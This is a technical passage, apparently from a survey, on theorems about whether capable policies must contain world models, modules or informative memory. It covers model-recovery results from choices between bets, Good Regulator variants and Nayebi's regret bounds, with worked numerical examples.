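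*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalises connections in networks trained to navigate. As the penalty rose, separate modules for the x and y directions emerged. At higher penalties, the networks used only information about the goal, and beyond a certain threshold, performance collapsed. The structure therefore depended on the size of the penalty as well as on how well the network did its task.

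In these experiments, good performance on a fixed goal wasn't enough to produce modules, but varying the goals or penalizing connections could. Agents differ from Kashtan and Alon's circuits in an important way, because an agent has to handle different goals without being rewired. The circuits received no goal as an input, and mutation rewired them whenever the goal changed, so the experiment selected for circuits that evolution could adapt quickly. The subtasks could also be done in parallel, whereas a planner depends on information from a world model. The team that Wentworth mentored proposed experiments in which one subtask depends on the result of another. A direct test for agents would keep the environment's dynamics fixed, vary the goal given to the network, and examine whether prediction and choice end up in separate parts of it.

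### Degrees, tolerances and sub-agents

A yes-or-no definition is easier to refute, since one clear counterexample is enough. But it must draw a sharp line between cases that differ only slightly, such as a search process that accepts ten goals and one that accepts eleven. Altair's scale from 0 to 1 avoids this and allows a theorem to guarantee more structure as performance improves. However, the scores need to be defined, because 0.6 could mean that the search part handles 60 per cent of the test goals, or that it handles all of them but leaks information. Reporting the range of goals and the leak separately would be more informative than combining them.

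Different measures of the same property can also disagree. Wentworth's team found that one measure of modularity could show a significant effect where another showed none. Daniel Filan, who had co-written papers reporting modularity in trained networks, told them that a different measure showed no more modularity than expected by chance. A target therefore has to specify its measure before anyone looks at the systems. It also has to specify who chooses the division into parts. Eleven gates can be divided into two groups in 1,023 ways, and the number roughly doubles with each additional gate. If one good division is enough, an inspector may have to search through a huge number of them, and may find some that look good by chance.

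Exact separation suits small circuits, where one can trace every wire. Tests of physical systems need a tolerance, but measurements of shared information depend on the situations the system encounters. If a deterministic program runs only once, from a fixed start in a fixed environment, all its variables are constants, so they share zero bits and every possible division passes the test. The target therefore has to specify a distribution over environments and goals that makes the variables vary. Even then, a part that does nothing is perfectly isolated, so the test also has to check what each part contributes. Nayebi's informational modularity is a different requirement from separate wiring, because it concerns the content of a policy's memory. Researchers who look for planning inside trained networks also have to decide how much separation they require.

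If a program contains sub-agents, its score depends on how its parts are counted. A program might use simple reflexes in 99 rounds out of 100 and a complete planner in the remaining one. It scores 1 if we count only its most agent-like part, and 0.01 if we weight the parts by how often they run. The higher score is more relevant to safety because a planner that rarely runs may still do harm. A selection theorem can cover only the parts that contribute to performance, but any lower bound it gives for one of them is also a lower bound for the most agent-like part.

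Scoring each part separately can miss structure that is spread across a system. Flint gives the example of a computer that sends out robots and copies the successful designs. He writes that any model or planning process is distributed across the computer, the robots and the world around them. Each part would therefore score close to zero, and the score for the whole would depend on whether trial and error counts as search. Whoever sets the target has to decide what the system includes before applying the definition, because counting only the computer would leave out the robots that gather its information.

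## Results that recover a model of the environment from a capable policy

Some of the strongest theorems related to the agent-structure problem treat the policy as a black box and compute facts about its environment from its choices, without defining the parts of a world model. *General agents contain world models* compares this approach, model recovery, with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a model and a policy, and model recovery derives the model from a policy and its goals.

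### Policies that withstand changes to their environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a policy that makes a single decision. The policy's environment is a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and the probabilities of each variable given the ones that influence it. The policy observes some of the variables, and a known utility function scores its decision.

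The environment may then change. A local change alters one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or swapping 0 and 1. A mixture makes one of several local changes at random, with known probabilities. The policy is given the change or mixture that applies and has to do well without retraining. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment with uncertain effects on their diseases.

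"Robust agents learn causal world models" proves that if a policy is optimal under every mixture of local changes to the environment, its decisions determine all the causal arrows and probabilities among the variables that directly or indirectly influence the utility. If the policy has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to that regret, and some weak arrows may be undetectable. The paper also proves the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret under such changes.

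A small example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose a policy has to guess, without any observations, whether a machine is faulty. Faults occur with probability 0.3, so it guesses "no". If somebody deliberately breaks the machine in a fraction q of cases, the probability of a fault rises to q + 0.3(1 − q), and the best guess becomes "yes" when this passes ½, at q = 2/7. An observer who knows only that the guess changes at 2/7 can solve for the original 0.3. To find out whether humidity causes faults, the observer repeats the test with the humidity fixed at a low value and then at a high one. If the switching point moves, humidity influences faults, because fixing the humidity would not move it if faults influenced humidity instead.

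The theorem requires the best decision to depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise one fixed decision would be optimal whatever they were. It also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average, and so never affects the optimal decision. Robustness to every mixture of changes to every variable is a very strong premise, although Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still reveal part of the model.

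The most restrictive assumption is that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility. This suits prediction and diagnosis, but it excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, where actions matter because they change the state. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped, because it mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect those variables.

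### How a choice between two bets reveals a probability

In the 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues, the environment is fixed and the goals vary. A deterministic policy receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state at some point and a different state at the very next step, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. A policy has a shortfall of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

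Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. A trial consists of going to s, taking action a there and seeing whether the next state is s′, which counts as a success. The observer offers the policy a choice between two bets on N trials:

- take action a now, and then have at most k successes;
- take some other action b now, and then have more than k successes.

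The opening action only shows which bet the policy has chosen. Once the policy has taken it, the other bet is lost.

After that, the policy can't influence how many trials succeed. It can choose its route back to s between trials, but every state is reachable and there is no deadline, so a suitable route gets there with probability 1. To prove that no policy does better, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that returns to s immediately from anywhere, and show that even this would not raise the chance of winning. The number of successes X therefore follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability p. The best possible chance of winning is P(X ≤ k) for the first bet and P(X > k) for the second.

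The observer asks for the policy's opening action at k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An optimal policy bets on "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches the median of X. The median is always within 1 of Np, so dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of p.

A policy with a shortfall may switch too early or too late, but it can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance is at least 1 − δ times the chance of the better one. With p = 0.3 and N = 50, this gives:

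| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Permitted bet, δ = 0.1 | Permitted bet, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.921 | More than k | More than k |
| 11 | 0.139 | 0.861 | More than k | Either |
| 14 | 0.447 | 0.553 | More than k | Either |
| 15 | 0.569 | 0.431 | At most k | Either |
| 18 | 0.859 | 0.141 | At most k | Either |
| 19 | 0.915 | 0.085 | At most k | At most k |

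With δ = 0.1, the policy has to switch at exactly 15, so the estimate is 15/50 = 0.3. With δ = 0.9, the policy may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, and it can switch anywhere from 11 to 19. The estimate then lies between 0.22 and 0.38, which is still within 0.08 of p.

The general bound comes from the same comparison. Let k\* be the first k at which the policy bets on "at most k". Then P(X ≤ k\*) is at least 1 − δ times P(X > k\*), and since the two add up to 1, P(X ≤ k\*) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The policy's choice at k\* − 1 gives the same lower limit for P(X ≥ k\*). So k\* can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a random variable is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Together, these inequalities imply that t² is at most 1/(1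 − δ), so k\* is within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of Np. Each trial takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one, so N trials need a depth of n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N gives

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p̂ is the estimate.

For p = 0.3 and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.07 when δ = 0.1 and about 0.2 when δ = 0.9. Both are well above the actual worst errors in the table, because Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution. At depth 3, which allows one trial, the bound for δ = 0.1 is 0.48. At depth 1 the denominator is zero, so there is no useful bound.

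For any δ below 1, the bound goes to zero as the depth increases. In this example, it falls to 0.01 at a depth of about 4,700 with δ = 0.1 and about 42,000 with δ = 0.9. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues also derive a better rate, with the error shrinking like δ/√n + 1/n.

Rare transitions are much harder to recover. If p is 0.001, fifty trials contain no success 95 per cent of the time. A policy with δ = 0.1 will then choose "at most 0" immediately, and the observer will record the transition as impossible. The error bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the true probability. Guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of p would require a depth of about 222,000. A target that requires a complete model therefore has to specify whether the error may be large relative to the probability, which matters most if the rare transition is an accident.

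### Why goals one step ahead reveal nothing

The theorem gives no bound at depth 1, and the companion theorem on one-step goals shows that no bound is possible if all the goals concern the next state.

The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effect. For any one-step goal, every action then has the same chance of success, so every choice is optimal. The same choices are optimal whether s′ follows s with probability 0.01 or 0.99, so no one can infer that probability from the choices alone.

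The pairs of bets work even in this environment. A one-step goal makes the policy compare the effects of two actions, which are the same here. Both bets in a pair are about the same transition, so the policy instead compares that transition's frequency with a number the observer has chosen. A single trial is enough to show whether the transition's probability p is above or below ½, and more trials give a finer estimate. Long goals reveal more because they repeat the same event many times, though no repetition requires a long plan.

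### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested the method on policies that don't satisfy the theorem's premise. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state could lead to at most five different states. They trained ten agents on records of random moves at each of eleven lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The observer used a simplified algorithm that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

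| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case shortfall was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that value. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the average shortfall was low, and their mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that a limit on average regret, as in Nayebi's version, may be enough to recover an accurate model.

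The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because all the agents estimated an explicit model from their records and planned with it. The algorithm used only the agents' choices, but the experiment just shows that it can recover a model known to be there. Agents trained without an explicit model would be a better test.

The errors also suggest that the algorithm recovered the agents' own models, mistakes included. Longer goals hardly helped the agents with 500 steps of experience, whose error stayed near 0.16. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 10,000 steps has tried each of them about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from a perfect record of 100 tries would give a mean error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 measured at the greatest depth, so almost all the remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned. This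 agrees with the paper's remark that the same algorithm returns a policy's own model if the policy does well by the standards of that model instead of the real environment.

A partial target could be to recover either the real environment or the policy's beliefs about it, which can differ. The theorem assumes that the policy actually succeeds, which makes the two match.

### Policies that act at random, and simpler goals

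*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, first removes the assumption that the policy is deterministic. For a given k, a random policy might choose "at most k" with probability 0.6 and "more than k" with probability 0.4, instead of always making the same bet.

This makes a shortfall of ½ too large. A policy that tosses a coin between the bets, and then plays the chosen one as well as possible, wins with probability

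½ P(X ≤ k) + ½ P(X > k) = ½

for every k. No bet can have a chance above 1, so the coin-tosser always has at least half the best possible chance. Its choices are the same for every p and reveal nothing. A deterministic policy with a shortfall of 0.9, by contrast, still reveals p to within 0.08 in the example above.

If the shortfall is below ½, the policy must favour the better bet once that bet's chance is far enough above ½. With δ = 0.1, it must do so from a chance of about 0.56. The observer looks for the largest k at which the policy is at least as likely to choose "more than k" as "at most k". With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error for N trials is at most

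√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and fifty trials, the bound is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic policy. It rises to about 0.19 at δ = 0.45 and goes to infinity as δ approaches ½. The observer also needs to know how likely each opening action is. If the policy is a closed box, the observer has to estimate this by asking the same question many times, and the bound doesn't include those extra queries.

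Cifuentes also requires the policy to be good at fewer goals. In the goal language of the 2025 paper, expressing a choice between bets on 50 trials requires listing every possible order of successes and failures, about 10^15 sequences. His goals offer only two sequences, r successes in a row or m failures in a row. If p is the probability of success, the policy's choice shows whether p^r or (1 − p)^m is larger. For p = 0.3 and m = 50, an optimal policy prefers the successes up to r = 14 and the failures from r = 15 on. Solving p^r = (1 − p)^50 for r = 14 and r = 15 gives bounds on p of 0.292 and 0.302.

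The number of possible goals with two sequences grows exponentially with depth, whereas the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially. For deterministic policies, Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks like log n/n, which is faster than 1/√n. He again assumes that the shortfall is below ½, but only to simplify the proof, and he expects the method to work without this limit. The faster rate is an improvement only for imperfect policies, because the 2025 analysis already gives 1/n for optimal ones when n is large, which is slightly better than log n/n.

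The simpler goals are also harder to test. In the example with p = 0.3 and m = 50, the best possible policy achieves its goal about once in 21 million attempts when r = 14, and about once in 56 million when r = 15. No tester could establish by trial that a policy succeeds even 90 per cent as often as that. With the original pairs of bets, the better bet always has at least a ½ chance of success, so a few hundred attempts would give a reasonable estimate. A smaller set of goals makes the theorem stronger, but a target for real systems also needs goals that a good policy achieves often enough to measure.

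### Hidden states

The theorem for random policies also holds, with the same error bound, in partially observed environments. Once the policy has chosen its bet, it can move at random, so whatever it observes, it will eventually be in s and take action a there. The next state is then s′ with probability p. The policy therefore completes a particular order of r successes and N − r failures with probability p^r(1 − p)^(N − r), as it would if it observed the full state. The chances of the two bets and the rest of the proof are unchanged.

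Because the goals name the true states, this result covers even an environment in which all states look alike. The policy must then get p right without ever observing a success, which can happen only if someone supplied the value or by chance. The theorem therefore applies here to policies that no ordinary training could produce.

Goals stated in terms of observations would avoid this, but as noted earlier, an observer can learn nothing from them in such an environment. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer can recover from these goals in cases between this extreme and full observation. Answering that question would be a good partial target, because a system can learn only from what it observes, and developers usually score it on what they observe.

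### Models of some actions only

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the premise in two other ways. The policy may fail on some tasks, and the recovered model has to cover only some actions. An action is "afforded" in a state if its result there is close enough to the intended one. Picking up a block is afforded when a robot hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room, because it would close on air.

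The premise is that, for a random task of depth n, the policy's regret exceeds ζ with a probability below δ. Regret is now the difference between the best chance of success and the policy's own, and δ is a proportion of tasks. For a deterministic policy and every afforded combination of state and action, the recovered probabilities satisfy

P(error ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ),

with φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)), for any ε above 0. Suppose that n is 100, ζ is 0.1 and the policy misses its regret limit on at most 5 per cent of tasks. Then φ is about 0.055, and the error is above 0.105 with a probability of at most 3 per cent. If the policy misses its limit on up to 30 per cent of tasks, the same formula gives a number above 1, which is no bound at all. At a depth of 1,000 it gives a 15 per cent chance of an error above 0.07.

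This premise from Khetarpal and colleagues suits real systems better than one that allows no complete failures, but it includes the doubtful assumption that whether a policy fails on one task is independent of how it does on the others. A real policy's failures are likely to cluster. A policy that is wrong about one transition will tend to choose the wrong bet for many neighbouring values of k, and the observer estimates that transition from those same tasks. The exponential decrease in the bound depends on failures being independent.

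The restriction to afforded actions helps set a target. It yields a model close to the one suggested in the previous section, which would have to predict the effects of every action that is useful for some goal in the test set. This model covers more than the actions a policy takes, and it doesn't have to predict what happens when an action misfires. But it could omit information that matters for safety, since an action that never has its intended effect may still do damage.

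The paper's experiments test whether a partial model makes planning more efficient. A language model proposed useful actions for moving blocks on a simulated table and predicted their results. With three blocks, a search limited to these actions needed 2.75 simulations on average to find a reward, while a search over all actions found no reward within its limit of four simulations. The experiments didn't involve recovering a model from a policy, so they don't test the theorem.

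### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Result | Policy | What it observes | Where it has to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Makes one decision | Some variables | Under all mixtures of local changes |
| Richens and colleagues | Deterministic | The whole state | On all goals up to a given depth |
| Cifuentes, random policies | May act at random | The whole state or a signal | On all goals up to a given depth, with a shortfall below ½ |
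| Cifuentes, simpler goals | Deterministic | The whole state | On choices between two sequences |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | Deterministic | The whole state | On most tasks, using afforded actions |

The 2025 result covers actions that change the environment, but its conclusion is weaker than that of the 2024 result. Suppose a needle and a valve always move together. The transition model gives the probability of each joint position, which is all a policy needs for any goal as long as nobody interferes. If somebody clamps the needle, it also matters which one moves the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one. Anyone setting a target that requires a causal model should therefore vary the environment as well as the goals.

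The steps from 2025 to 2026 were easier than they might appear. Partial observation is normally a serious obstacle, but not for goals that a policy can achieve by wandering about. When an assumption is this easy to drop, the test may never have relied on it. The 2025 theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but for each transition its proof uses only about one pair of bets for each value of k. A policy that was good at those bets and useless at everything else would yield an equally accurate model. A target should therefore state which goals its proof uses as well as which goals the policy is supposed to handle.

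The results from 2025 onwards all still assume the finite, unchanging environments described earlier, in which every state is reachable from every other. This excludes anything irreversible. For example, a robot can't measure how often a vase breaks by testing the same vase fifty times, because it can't make the vase whole again once it breaks. Goyal and Yadav's assumption that the environment can be reset to its starting state would solve this problem in a simulator, but not in a real house.

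All of these later results also need a policy that accepts many goals. The theorems don't apply to a thermostat or to the winning machines in the hidden-bit game, however well they perform, because each has only one goal. This differs greatly from Altair's template, which tests one policy in many environments rather than on many goals in one environment. An observer can query the policy's first action for each goal without running it, but needs separate grounds for the premise that it would achieve those goals.

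The lack of a deadline is probably the most useful assumption to change next. Suppose the trials take place in the first of ten rooms in a row. Walking directly back from the tenth room takes nine steps, while a walker that picks its direction at random in every room between the two ends takes 81 on average. Without a deadline, both are certain to return. With a limit of twenty steps, a policy would need information about the route to return reliably. But the chances of winning the two bets would then depend on the journeys as well as on p, so the switching point would no longer give p directly. A theorem that separated the effect of the journeys from that of p would require a policy to use information about one part of its environment to reach another.

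## Results on what an agent's memory must hold

The model-recovery theorems concern an environment's fixed rules. In a partially observed environment, a policy must also track its current situation, which requires remembering something about past observations. A series of theorems beginning in 1970 addresses what it must remember to perform well.

### The Good Regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) sets out to prove that nobody can control a system well without a model of it. Conant and Ashby hoped the result would guide brain research and the design of air traffic control. In their setting, the system's state s and the regulator's action r together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). The regulator may choose its action at random, with probability p(r | s). It is optimal if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible,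 so a perfect regulator always produces the same outcome.

Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to a state s with one action and sometimes with another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could take the action with the more common outcome more often. This would make the distribution of outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to s must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without changing the outcome. Doing this for every state leaves a function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model. They accept that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but consider those unnecessarily complex.

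A function is a very weak kind of model. Suppose that the state s and the regulator's output r are bits, and that the outcome is 1 only if both are 1. A regulator that always outputs 0 is optimal because it keeps the outcome at 0. Its constant output is a function of the state, so it counts as a model of the system even though the output carries no information about the state. Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same objection with a regulator that copies the state. Wentworth also points out that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state, so it never has to infer anything.

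Wentworth first replaces the state with data X. If X determines the state, the simplest optimal regulator's action is still a function of the state. If X leaves some doubt and the aim is to maximise expected utility, that regulator's action is a function of the posterior, the probability distribution over states given X. But the function may still be constant, and the regulator needn't calculate the posterior to act in accordance with it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* accepts that the original theorem, Wentworth's first repair and its own more general version establish nothing about structure.

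### Memory that has to serve many tasks

Wentworth's main repair, which others have named the Gooder Regulator theorem, divides the data into two rounds. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M and loses access to X. It then receives Y, which determines its task, and chooses an action using only M and Y. The theorem assumes that the regulator is optimal and that M contains as little information as optimal performance allows. The tasks must also be varied enough that any two different posteriors lead to different best actions in at least one possible task.

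If two values of X give the same posterior, every task has the same best action after both, so a summary that distinguished them would contain unnecessary information. If they give different posteriors, some task requires different actions, so the summary has to distinguish them. M therefore takes the same value for two values of X exactly when their posteriors are equal.

For example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the regulator receives three readings of it, each correct with probability 0.8. When the regulator can no longer see the readings, somebody offers it a ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1. The price may be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the regulator should buy whenever the probability that the bit is 1, given the readings, exceeds the price.

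| 1s among the three readings | Probability that the bit is 1 | Prices at which to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | None |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.985 | All three |

If the price were always 0.01, the regulator should always buy, so it would need no memory. If the price were always 0.5, it would need only one bit, to record which reading was more common. With all three prices possible, the regulator has to remember the number of 1s, which takes about 2 bits. It can forget the order of the readings, since the order doesn't affect the posterior. The readings contain about 2.8 bits, and a regulator without a memory limit could keep them all.

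The stored number is only a label for the posterior. If each reading were correct with probability 0.7, the four probabilities would be 0.07, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.93, but the best regulator would store the same numbers and buy at the same prices. Nobody could work out the probabilities from the memory or even the whole regulator. If every price between 0 and 1 were possible, the highest price at which the regulator buys for each stored number would give the probabilities, but that information would be in the rule that combines M with Y. For three prices, this rule can be a table with twelve entries, so the theorem doesn't require a planner.

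### What a policy without memory reveals

Calculating a posterior requires knowing the environment's rules, such as how reliable the readings are. A policy can reflect such rules even without memory. The result of Harwood and colleagues described earlier shows that, in a fully observed environment with k states and m actions, the best policy for a single reward carries exactly k log₂ m bits about the transition model.

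The result holds whether the policy maximises total reward over a fixed number of steps, discounted reward or the long-run average. It also holds for any starting distribution the observer has over environments, uniform or not, that relabelling the actions would leave unchanged. For any other starting distribution, k log₂ m is an upper limit. The proof that ties are negligible uses the fact that an analytic function, one that a power series can represent around every point, is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. The difference in performance between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where it isn't zero.

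An environment with two states, one good and one bad, and two actions is small enough to check by hand. Its four free probabilities are the chances of reaching the good state with each action from each state. To spend as much time as possible in the good state, a policy should take the action with the higher chance in each state. The best of the four policies therefore shows which action is better in each state, which is 2 bits of information. An observer who began with an estimate of ½ for every probability and then learned this policy would raise the estimate to ⅔ for the chosen actions and lower it to ⅓ for the others. But the policy would be the same whether the two actions' chances were 0.02 and 0.01 or 0.9 and 0.3.

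The gap between the number of bits and the number of probabilities widens in larger environments, because the number of bits grows linearly with the number of states while the number of probabilities grows quadratically. The proof doesn't cover the goals used in the 2025 recovery theorem, which specify sequences of states and actions.

### Nayebi's bound for average regret

Nayebi uses bets both to recover an environment's rules and to establish what a memory must distinguish. His basic lemma concerns a choice between two bets, exactly one of which will win. Let m be the margin, the distance of either bet's chance from ½, and let w be the probability that the policy chooses the worse bet. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m, and choosing the worse one costs 2m, so the regret is

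δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the margin is at least γ, then w is at most δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). For chances of 0.75 and 0.25, c is ⅔, so a policy with a regret of 0.05 chooses the worse bet at most 7.5 per cent of the time. For chances of 0.51 and 0.49, a policy with the same regret could choose the worse bet every time.

Nayebi applies this to the bets in the 2025 theorem on whether a transition will occur at most k times or more often in n trials. The policy may act at random, and only its average regret over all transitions and all values of k has to be small. The observer adds up the probabilities with which the policy chooses "more than k" over all k. For an optimal policy, this sum is the median number of successes. An imperfect policy can distort the sum where the margin is small, but this happens only for values of k near the mean. Elsewhere, the lemma limits the distortion.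 If the average regret is at most δ̄, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c(γ), with t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)),

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. One may choose any γ between 0 and ½.

With an average regret of 0.05 and a margin of 0.25, the bound for 100 trials is 0.17 + 0.075, or about 0.25, plus the small term. For 10,000 trials it is about 0.09, nearly all of which comes from the regret. Choosing another γ lowers the bound a little, but no number of trials brings it below δ̄. In the 2025 theorem, by contrast, the error goes to zero for any worst-case shortfall below 1.

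The difference arises because a policy can fail completely on a few tasks and still have low average regret. If one in twenty transitions never occurs, and the policy gets every bet about those transitions wrong, its average regret and the observer's average error both stay near 0.05, however many trials there are.

In large environments, even a constant policy can satisfy the premise of low average regret. With 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Suppose a policy always bets that a transition will occur "at most k" times in n trials. If the transition has probability p, this is the worse bet only when k is below about np, which is a proportion p of the possible values. With many trials, the average regret is therefore at most about 0.05. The observer concludes that every transition is impossible, with an average error of exactly 0.05.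 This agrees with Nayebi's theorem, but the policy contains no information about its environment. A target based on average regret should therefore require a regret well below one divided by the number of states, or give more weight to transitions that actually occur.

Nayebi also considers what causal knowledge the recovered model contains. If taking an action amounts to intervening in the environment, the model gives the effects of interventions, but it doesn't settle what would have happened if the policy had acted differently. Suppose a lamp lights up half the time whichever of two buttons, A or B, one presses. In one version, a hidden coin toss alone decides whether it lights up. In the other, the coin toss decides which button works. The transition model is the same for both versions, but if pressing A lit the lamp, pressing B instead would also have lit it in the first version and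 not in the second.

### Optimal bets that hide the predictive state

For partially observed environments, Nayebi replaces transitions with tests. A test fixes a sequence of actions and a set of possible observation sequences. The policy predicts whether the observations will fall in this set, and then the actions are carried out in the environment. The prediction does not affect the environment. The predictive state consists of the probabilities of success on all tests, given the history so far. It contains all the information in the history that helps predict future observations.

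If q is the proportion of tests with a margin of at least γ, and δ̄ is the average regret, the policy's average probability of a wrong report on those tests is at most δ̄/(q c(γ)). If half of all tests have a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret is 0.05, this bound is 15 per cent. Here Nayebi excludes tests on which one answer is nearly always right, by requiring both "yes" and "no" to be clearly correct in some minimum proportion of cases. This prevents a constant policy from passing.

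Nayebi uses a four-state environment to prove that even a policy that always reports correctly may not reveal the predictive state. At first, the observation is the same whatever the hidden state. Afterwards, the policy observes 0 forever with probability r, or 1 forever with probability 1 − r, where r is more than ½. No action changes this. For any test, the correct report is "yes" if the test's set includes the sequence of all 0s, and "no" otherwise. The reports are therefore the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, although the predictive states differ.

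To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the policy choose between a test and a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, which is similar to varying the price of the ticket. The observer uses K evenly spaced values of λ and estimates the test's probability as the proportion of them for which the policy prefers the test. With ten values from 0.05 to 0.95, an optimal policy prefers the test "only 0s" six times if r = 0.6 and nine times if r = 0.9, so both estimates are exactly right.

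For an imperfect policy, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ now averages over the lotteries as well. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.05, this bound is 0.1025. That is a weak guarantee, because always guessing ½ would give a mean squared error of 0.083 if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an average regret of 0.001, the bound is 0.0045, or a typical error of about 0.07. Recovering predictions therefore requires a much better policy than the averages in the previous example suggest.

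The observer also has to repeat this for every history and test of interest. A compact set of rules for updating the predictions would be more useful. Nayebi shows how to recover one if every prediction is a linear combination of the predictions for d core tests. The method requires d suitable histories that the observer can return to. It also requires very low regret, because the bound on the total squared error is d²(1 + AO) times the bound for a single prediction, where A and O are the numbers of actions and observations. With five core tests, four actions and ten observations, the factor is 1,025.

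### Histories that memory may not merge

Nayebi's theorem on memory applies the betting lemma to two histories with the same latest observation. If the policy's memory is in the same state after both, it must report "yes" with the same probability q after each. On a test where "yes" is correct after one history and "no" after the other, the policy errs with probabilities 1 − q and q, which average to one half. If both margins are at least γ, its average regret on this pair and test is at least c(γ)/2. Over a set of pairs and tests, the memory can therefore merge histories with opposite correct reports in at most a proportion 2δ̄/c(γ) of cases.

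In the noisy signal example, the readings 1, 1, 0 and the readings 0, 0, 0 both end in 0. The next reading will be 1 with probability 0.68 after the first sequence and 0.21 after the second. The smaller margin is 0.18, so c is about 0.53, and a memory that merges the two sequences has an average regret of at least 0.26 on this test. If the average regret over all pairs and tests is 0.05, the memory can make such mergers in at most 19 per cent of cases.

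This theorem requires neither an optimal policy nor the smallest possible memory, so it applies more widely than the Gooder Regulator theorem, but its conclusion is weaker. The readings 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1 give posteriors of 0.985 and 0.8, and another 1 is the better bet after both. For some bets on longer runs of readings, the two histories do call for opposite reports, but never with a margin above about 0.05, so merging them does little harm. Wentworth's regulator has to distinguish them because one of the tickets costs 0.9. If a partial target's conclusion is that memory must hold a posterior, its tasks have to include varied odds.

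### Modularity, changing conditions and convergence

Nayebi derives three further results from the theorem on memory. The modularity result assumes that the tests fall into separate groups, and that each group contains tests which require opposite reports after different histories. A policy with low overall regret must then preserve the relevant distinctions for every group. If a group makes up a proportion p of the tests, the proportion of mergers in it can be at most 2δ̄/(p c(γ)). With four equal groups, a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, this limit is 0.6. Lowering it to 0.06 would require an average regret of 0.005.

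Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't require the memory to have separate parts. The 15-position dial from the discussion of finite-state machines preserves the remainders on division by 3 and by 5, so it satisfies the condition for tests about both remainders, as does the device with two separate registers.

The result on changing conditions assumes that the evaluation switches between regimes, and that the same test can require opposite reports in different regimes. The memory must then be in different states whenever confusing two regimes would reverse a clear bet. Nayebi compares this with emotions, which affect behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about experience. The proof supports less than this comparison suggests, because a policy that stored the whole history would meet the requirement without a separate variable for the regime.

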